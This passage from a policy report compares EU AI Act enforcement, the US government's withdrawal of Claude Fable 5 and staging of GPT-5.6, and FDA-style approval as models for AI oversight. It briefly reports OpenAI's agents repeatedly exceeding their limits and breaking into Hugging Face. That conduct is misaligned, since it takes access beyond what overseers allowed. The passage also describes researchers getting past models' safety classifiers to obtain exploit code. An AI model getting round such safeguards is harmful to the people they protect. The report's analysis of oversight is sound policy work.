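In November, outside researchers find a way of phrasing requests that gets a third of the dangerous ones through. This undermines Alder's justification, so the company must update its Model Report. The act's scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert. After consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself.

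If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require better safeguards. It can also tell Alder to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Alder offers to rebuild its filters, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. If Alder refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it up to €300m, assuming a worldwide turnover of €10bn.

By then, customers have had the model for more than two months. The Commission can still get it withdrawn if Alder runs it on its own servers, but not if Alder has published the weights.

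### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation either to check compliance when the company's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It doesn't require harm to have occurred first.

The European Commission can get better access to a model than OpenAI has agreed to give its evaluators. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's weights, source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert's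 appointment but does not choose the replacement.

After an evaluation, the Commission can "request" measures from a company, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. A company that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a large developer, this maximum is far higher than the $3m maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

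The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures that keep a model off the market in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, one based on a first look at the evidence, that the company has broken the act. This power is close to a veto, but the AI Office has to discover the problem before the release, and a company doesn't have to send its Model Report early enough to help.

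The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

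The documents were titled "Simple request for information". The act allows fines for failing to answer a request about a general-purpose model, although the separate rules for AI systems let a company decline to answer a simple request.

On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had repeatedly exceeded their limits, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on companies' statements. As of early December, the requests for information still seem to have been its most forceful formal step.

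Politics may be one reason for caution. After the Commission announced an €890m fine against Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers the AI Office would have to confront are American. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape enforcement for years. By that measure the Commission has started slowly, though four months is not long for a new regulator to build a case that would hold up in court.

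### What the duty to justify achieves

Requiring companies to explain their decisions in writing to an outsider should improve some of those decisions. Under the Code, Google would have to describe to the AI Office how it reached a decision like the one to launch Bard. That would make it riskier to hide a recommendation. However, the only advice the Code expressly requires a company to report is advice from outside, so a company might leave out its own employees' dissent.

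The AI Office may also know things about GPT-6 Astra that the public doesn't. If OpenAI placed the model on the EU market, it should have explained in its Model Report why it found the risks acceptable. That explanation would presumably cover whether a 91.5% refusal rate was good enough.

The company chooses much of the evidence the AI Office sees, because it designs most of the tests and picks the outside evaluators. But it must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Random samples make it harder to hide a pattern of problems behind a good average score.

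Employees and contractors can also report problems anonymously through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. Unlike OpenAI's pilot and the Illinois law, the inbox gives employees a private route to the people checking the company's claims. Members of the public have less access, because the general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers.

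The AI Office can legally look beyond what a company reports. How often it does so will depend on its staff and on test environments that are not yet finished. Until it tests more models itself, it will rely mostly on the information companies send.

The objection that the AI Office acts too late is harder to answer. The company has to justify releasing a model, but after the release, the Commission can require new safeguards for a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The burden of proof therefore moves to the regulator just as the public is exposed to the risk. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays on the market.

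*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, and between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits before deployment would be effective. The survey measured opinion, and nobody has tested whether earlier review by the AI Office would prevent harm. But earlier review would be simple to introduce. If companies had to submit the Model Report 20 business days before release, the AI Office would have time to use its interim power, and a company that heard nothing could still go ahead. This would delay every new model by about a month, including the safe ones.

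## The US government holds back two models: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government held back two AI models, although no federal law required companies to get approval for new models. The European Union's enforcement powers were still two months away. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch and persuaded OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a few customers at first. Both companies had wanted to sell their models widely, but the government prevented this for two or three weeks.

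### Voluntary testing and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models for threats to national security. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships.

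Under these agreements CAISI can test models before and after release. Companies often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a criminal could do after getting past the filters. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be classified. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST presents the agreements as a way to drive "voluntary product improvements". As NIST describes them, CAISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous but can't stop the release.

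On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use that test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that let developers ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

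The order puts the 30 days before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The public might therefore wait longer. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only two. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

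That denial applies only to one section of the order. Other clauses preserve agencies' powers under other laws and rule out any right that a company could enforce in court. A developer could follow the voluntary framework fully and still have no protection if an agency used a different power, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

The order also has gaps that could let risks go unnoticed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The test also concerns only hacking, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen.

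### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the defensive security programme. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, but was now relying on these classifiers to make a model of the same class safe for everyone.

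Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past those filters, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An unnamed person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, as reprinted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

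In a letter that Anthropic received on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before it exported Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 or gave any foreign national access to them, even inside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

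### The evidence for the recall

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic argued that this was trivial. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these tests are right, a foreign intelligence service lost almost none of the abilities in Amazon's report when Fable 5 went offline.

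This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it is more convincing here than usual because Anthropic compared specific outputs instead of estimating what competitors' models might do. But the government could reasonably worry about abilities that were not in the report. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic would not sell to the public, with filters added. An outsider had already got past part of those filters, which is some evidence that a bigger bypass exists.

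Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would unlock only those requests. None of its testers had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. It also doubted that any company could make a model completely resistant to such methods, and argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model. I think a regulator would have to answer this kind of objection in writing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter two days after the order.

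The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he did not give the facts behind this concern. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic said it had received evidence of the bypass only verbally.

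Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) relayed the administration's position that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken those concerns to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this at a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

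According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards and a strengthened version, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The recall is hard to explain if the researchers already thought so on 12 June, but they may equally have reached that view only after two weeks of testing. Outsiders can't tell which without the researchers' assessment.

### Whether using a model is an export

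The Commerce Department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and its power to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

Lawyers doubted that either power applied. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce took two novel steps by treating the model itself as controlled technology and remote use of it as an export. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that Commerce may not already have that power. The military-intelligence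 rule also applies to a list of countries, while Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's likely defence, which is that access to a model may leak some of its technology because someone can train a copy on its answers to a huge number of questions (distillation). But the same regulations don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export of the underlying technology, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the original from it. By that comparison, the possibility of distillation isn't enough to make access an export.

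Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. That probably left the court with little to decide, so the next company given such an order would face the same legal uncertainty.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

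By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research.

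Some of these promises have little to do with the bypass. Four weeks earlier, the executive order had left pre-release access up to each developer. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and may have been happy to do more, but it made the larger promise while its best public model was off the market. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

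### GPT-5.6: a request OpenAI could refuse

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI, and without a legal order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, reports that the company had shown the government its plans and the abilities of three new models, of which Sol was the strongest. At the government's request, OpenAI would release the models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company objected in the same announcement that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

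Other details rest on unnamed sources:

- The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.
- A source also told Axios that Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.
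- CAISI did further testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop*, a report from 7 July. The same source said the administration had then given a "green light" for the public launch.

About 20 organisations took part in the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It is less certain how much control the government had over that list. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' names. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers, in a process that the company described as sharing names and receiving feedback. That requirement fits the statement to OpenAI's staff about approval "customer by customer".

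OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that the administration had cleared them. "No such permission is required or granted", the official told Axios, adding that release decisions rested "entirely with the companies".

The official was probably right legally, but OpenAI had just watched Commerce take a competitor's model off the market. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. OpenAI could refuse the request only by risking an order. Officials also sometimes used the language of permission. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

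The review seems to have concerned what customers might do with GPT-5.6. That same month, OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model to break into Hugging Face, a different danger that the review would not have helped with.

### Standards, reasons and appeals

The two interventions differed in form but left similar gaps in the public record.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Licence requirement three days after launch | Request before launch |
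| Person who signed | Howard Lutnick | No signed request made public |
| Official reason | Possible diversion to foreign military intelligence | No detailed reason published |
| Published pass mark | None | None |
| Way to challenge it | Apply for a licence or sue | No formal decision to challenge |
| Delay before general access | 19 days | 13 days |

The legal standard for Fable 5 was an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. This is about as vague as Google DeepMind's promise to release a model when the risk is acceptable. It doesn't set a limit on how good at hacking a model may be, or set how hard its safeguards must be to bypass.

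On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick to explain the restriction by 26 June. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), contains 12 questions, including which tests supported the finding, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what would end the restriction and who would decide. Lutnick's public statement on lifting the restriction, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not explain what had made those risks acceptable.

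The government's procedure for stopping a product used by the public was also faster, and involved less internal review, than its procedure for approving a single export shipment. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. Kessler said the recall had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

The government did not publish a weighing of the benefits for either intervention. Officials probably considered them informally, since the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, where a defensive tool does the most good. But the order covered all foreign nationals, so allied countries also lost a defensive tool, and a hospital in Canada faced much the same restriction as a foreign army. OpenAI published its side of the argument, reporting that Sol had found flaws in the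 Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. The company expected "substantial benefit for legitimate defensive work".

Both companies would have found it difficult to appeal. Applying for a licence wouldn't have let Anthropic contest the finding that its model was dangerous, because an application is a request for permission. OpenAI had even less to contest because, according to the White House, the government had made no decision.

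### The framework nobody can read

The voluntary framework required by the June order was supposed to replace this improvisation. Officials finished it around the beginning of August, and the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. An official said the White House didn't have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

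People briefed on the document told Axios that the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026). It does not clearly define either of those last two conditions. The list of trusted partners is also secret, and smaller laboratories have objected to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

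The government has good reason to keep the test itself secret, because a company could train its model to do well on published questions and an adversary could learn what worries officials. This doesn't justify hiding who must submit a model, what happens next and who decides. A start-up outside the discussions can't tell whether its next model will be covered.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. The framework reportedly rules out restricting them after release, but nobody can recall an open model once it is out, so review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Under the reported definition, the framework would not cover a successor to gpt-oss, however good it was at hacking.

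Later releases, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, were also staged, and the government saw Argon early. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyber risk, a level GPT-5.6 had not reached. Because the government's threshold is secret, outsiders can't check whether it judged Astra, the more dangerous model, at least as strictly as GPT-5.6.

### Was the government right to step in?

The strongest point in the government's favour is that Anthropic obeyed the same day. METR could criticise gpt-oss and Google's reviewers could object to Bard, but neither could stop the company from going ahead. The government, which earned nothing from the product, stopped a launch that Anthropic still defended. Officials may also have had information about foreign intelligence services that no outside evaluator could have.

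A short delay also costs fairly little. The hypothetical release described earlier would bring society $5bn of benefit and risk $400bn of harm. If the benefit arrives evenly over one year, a 19-day delay costs about $260m. That is worthwhile if the delay lowers the chance of harm by at least 0.065 percentage points, or about one in 1,500. A government can therefore reasonably hold a model for a few weeks on evidence that would be far too weak to justify a permanent ban.

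Holding back a model only works if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. Otherwise the same harm happens 19 days later. Anthropic improved Fable 5's filters, although by its own account they now block something that was never very dangerous. A recall also disrupts customers more than a launch delay of the same length, because they have already built the model into their work and first learn of the problem when their software stops working.

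Critics of the interventions mostly accept that the government should have some power over dangerous releases, but they object to the lack of rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another and nobody could prove it.

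There were grounds for that suspicion. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. In June the government sent Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties, but sent OpenAI a request. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, though Anthropic said that model could do everything shown in Amazon's report.

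Retaliation is probably not the whole explanation. The government held back OpenAI's model within two weeks, and it treated the two companies differently partly because Anthropic had already launched. But relations with officials clearly mattered, even though they don't affect how well a model can hack. By September Lutnick was saying that Anthropic was "back on the right side". Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that an Anthropic representative's conversations with him and the National Cyber Director had been instrumental in repairing the relationship, and that personality differences had made the original clash worse.

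Another weakness is that if any bypass can lead to a recall, an unscrupulous company could easily get a rival's product removed. Amazon, which played a part in this recall, sells access to Claude through its cloud service and also develops its own models. Its researchers may have acted entirely in the public interest, and companies should report flaws they find in one another's safeguards.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for such findings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic would presumably give Amazon's finding a low score on the first criterion. Commerce might disagree, but it would have to explain why, and Congress could ask whether Commerce had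 scored GPT-5.5 the same way. The drawback is that the companies are writing the scale themselves.

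## Drug approval as a model for AI

The Commerce Department had no published standard for judging Claude Fable 5 when it took the model off the market, and Anthropic says it received the evidence only verbally. People who want the government to have this power under fixed rules usually cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides which medicines companies may sell.

The FDA gained its power over new drugs after two disasters. In 1937 a drug maker tested a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go on to sell it unless the FDA objected within 60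 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days, required proof that a drug works, and barred companies from selling a drug until the FDA had approved it.

The European Union's AI Office is in a weaker position than the FDA was in 1938, because it may not see a company's reasons for releasing a model until the day of the release.

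### How the FDA weighs benefits against risks

Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send its plans to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial. The company also needs approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects the people in the trial. Many of these boards belong to the hospital or university running the trial, and others are commercial firms that the drug maker pays.

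Like the review that failed at Google, this one is done by people close to the project, but federal regulations set the board's test. The risks to participants must be "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits" and to the importance of what researchers may learn. "Reasonable" is no more precise than Google's "substantially", but the hospital can't relax the standard in a private meeting. The hospital's managers also can't approve a trial that the board has rejected, whereas OpenAI's management can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The FDA can also inspect a board and disqualify it.

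After the trials, the company applies for approval. The law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug has the effect the company claims. It also requires adequate tests showing that the drug is safe for the use on its label. Since almost every effective drug harms somebody, the FDA treats a drug as safe enough when its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients it is meant for. The company has to prove this, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

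The company also runs and pays for the trials. To compensate, the FDA usually discusses the design of the main trials with the company in advance, including which outcome will count as success, so the company can't easily pick a flattering measure afterwards. The FDA then obtains individual patients' data, has its own statisticians repeat the analysis, and can inspect the clinics where the trials took place. METR had much less information when it reviewed gpt-oss, since OpenAI never told it what result would have counted as dangerous.

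Since 2012 the law has also required a structured framework for weighing benefits against risks. Reviewers fill in a table with four rows: how serious the condition is, what treatments already exist, what benefit the trials showed, and what the risks are and how doctors could manage them. In each row they separate the evidence and its uncertainties from their conclusions. They then explain their overall judgement in prose. They usually don't calculate a score, so the weighing is still a matter of judgement, but a reader can find the row where they made it. Reviewers might accept a cancer drug that makes half its patients violently ill if the alternative is death within a year, but they would reject a hay fever pill with the same side effect.

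In difficult cases the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who hear the evidence in public and vote. The agency usually follows the vote but is not bound by it. When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its staff's reviews, sometimes including their disagreements. Until 2025 it kept most of its refusal letters confidential. A company that disagrees with a refusal can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

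The FDA keeps control over a drug after approving it. Companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them, and the agency can order further studies, change the label or withdraw its approval. It has similar powers over medical devices that contain AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several systems of AI governance and rates the FDA's oversight of those devices the strongest on accountability because the agency has powers to correct mistakes.

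### Aducanumab

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. The trials had the same design, and each had enrolled more than 1,600 patients. When Biogen analysed the complete data, one trial looked like a success. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, they had done slightly worse than the placebo group. About a third of patients on the high dose had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

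In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven advisers voted no and one was uncertain. The agency's statistical reviewer also thought the evidence was insufficient.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug's effect on a biological marker is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must also run a further trial. For aducanumab, the marker was amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, which the drug clearly reduced. The advisers had not voted on this argument, and an FDA official had told them at the meeting that the agency wasn't using plaque in this way. Three of them resigned after the approval. One, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called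 it probably the worst drug approval decision in recent US history.

After an investigation, staff of two committees of the House of Representatives reported in December 2022 that FDA and Biogen staff had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and that the agency had not kept proper records of all of them. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, so the advisers did not receive a fully separate account from the regulator. The FDA replied that its internal review had found the contacts appropriate and that it had based its decision on the science.

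By then Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling aducanumab and end the further trial. It said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

The FDA's defenders are right that the theory behind using amyloid as a marker had some basis, since lecanemab, a similar drug, slowed decline in a large trial and won full approval in 2023. But that is a weak excuse for using the theory to save an application after two trials had disagreed. Frequent contact between regulators and a company isn't improper in itself, and Barrett and colleagues wanted more contact with Google when they reviewed its safety case. But regulators who spend a year helping a company interpret its data may come to see the application as partly their own work.

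The FDA was formally about as independent of Biogen as a reviewer can be, since Biogen didn't appoint the agency's reviewers and could not sell the drug without their approval. That formal independence did not ensure independent judgement. CAISI could face the same problem, because Anthropic has promised to have technical staff work alongside the government's testers, who will need the staff's help to understand the models.

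Other people limited the damage because the advisers voted in public, the FDA published its statistician's objections, and Medicare decided separately whether to pay. By contrast, the public learned from leaks that Google's reviewers had objected to launching Bard.

### Fees from the industry

Drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's work since 1992. An application with clinical data costs more than $4m, and industry fees cover roughly two thirds of the budget for reviewing human drugs. The company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, and can't take its application to a more lenient reviewer. Under the Illinois act, by contrast, AI companies choose their auditor each year, so a strict auditor may not be rehired.

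The FDA depends on fees from the drug industry as a whole for most of its review budget. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. These goals include completing standard reviews in ten months and priority reviews in six. Nobody has shown that fees caused the approval of aducanumab, but depending on them gives the agency a reason to keep companies satisfied.

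The FDA answers to the president, who can replace its head. Marty Makary resigned as FDA commissioner in May 2026. BioWorld reports that Donald Trump would not say whether anyone had asked Makary to leave, but acknowledged that he "was having some difficulty". An AI regulator in the executive branch would be open to the same pressure.

### Proposals to copy the FDA

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering an executive order on new AI models. He said that models that might create vulnerabilities would go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Taken literally, this standard is stricter than drug law, because the FDA approves dangerous drugs if their benefits outweigh their risks.

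The idea lasted less than a day as a public position. That evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). The draft order that followed expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Trump still postponed signing it, saying it "could have been a blocker". The version he signed in June cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

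Görgen objects that the comparison made the plan look better than it was. Congress created the FDA as a civilian agency, its evaluations are public, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft assigned model testing to the National Security Agency, whose work is classified. He is right that a secret test with no appeal resembles drug approval only in that it happens before the product is sold.

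Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review to decide whether a model is safe to release. A model that failed could not go on sale. Blocks would be time-limited and, where possible, reversible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. The plan would create a standing government veto, though officials would have to base its use on evidence and explain their decisions. Sexton writes that he doesn't want to give the government such a veto, and he thinks it already has one.

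Sexton suggests that either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government could do the job. He says CAISI has a budget of $15m and needs at least $100m a year. It had about 30 staff in the spring, according to a think tank cited by Federal News Network, while the FDA's drug centre employs thousands. Sexton concedes that the AI companies would pay the private auditors, who might approve models without proper scrutiny, and that officials could misuse the power if CAISI held it. He also criticises the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July that relies on such auditors. Under the bill, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model, but nobody would have to decide before release whether to block it.

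Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has come closest to asking that AI pass the FDA's own test. He said on a podcast in October that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to IT之家's *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). In a Guardian interview published on 3 November, he called for companies to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

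This test is nearly the same as the one in Google's *AI Principles*, except that an outsider judges and the company bears the burden of proof. Hinton argued that thalidomide had shown how foolish it is to release a product and sue afterwards. American history supports him, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug. Salvador counts 17 affected births in the United States, compared with thousands in countries that had allowed it.

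### An open-ended product

A drug application names a condition, a dose and a group of patients, so reviewers can ask whether the drug works for those patients. But a single AI model may write software, discuss a user's divorce and explain virology, and its developer can't list every use in advance. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, points out that a model may also receive new tools after release, so an approval would have to specify the version and the uses examined.

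The difference between drugs and AI systems is partly one of degree. Doctors often prescribe approved drugs for conditions that are not on the label, and the FDA has not evaluated those uses. But a doctor can refuse to prescribe a drug, while most people use a chatbot without asking anyone.

Most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. The FDA had authorised no generative AI device when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the paper's explanation is that the agency may lack the tools to evaluate one. An AI regulator would have to start with generative systems, the kind the FDA finds hardest to evaluate.

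### No agreed trial

In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign people to receive the drug or a placebo, then count how many in each group recover, fall ill or die. Similar experiments can answer some questions about AI, such as whether a model helps doctors reach correct diagnoses, or whether volunteers with access to it do better at harmless laboratory tasks related to making a weapon.

Testers can't measure the chance of an AI catastrophe with a randomized trial, because nobody can release a model into half of a few thousand societies and compare the results. Instead, they have to test the steps that might lead to one, such as an attacker getting past the model's filters. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past a filter and all fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one such attempt in 1,000 would succeed. This assumes that real attackers try the same sorts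 of things as the testers. Unlike a virus in a drug trial, a hacker will deliberately keep searching for a phrase that gets through and may then share it.

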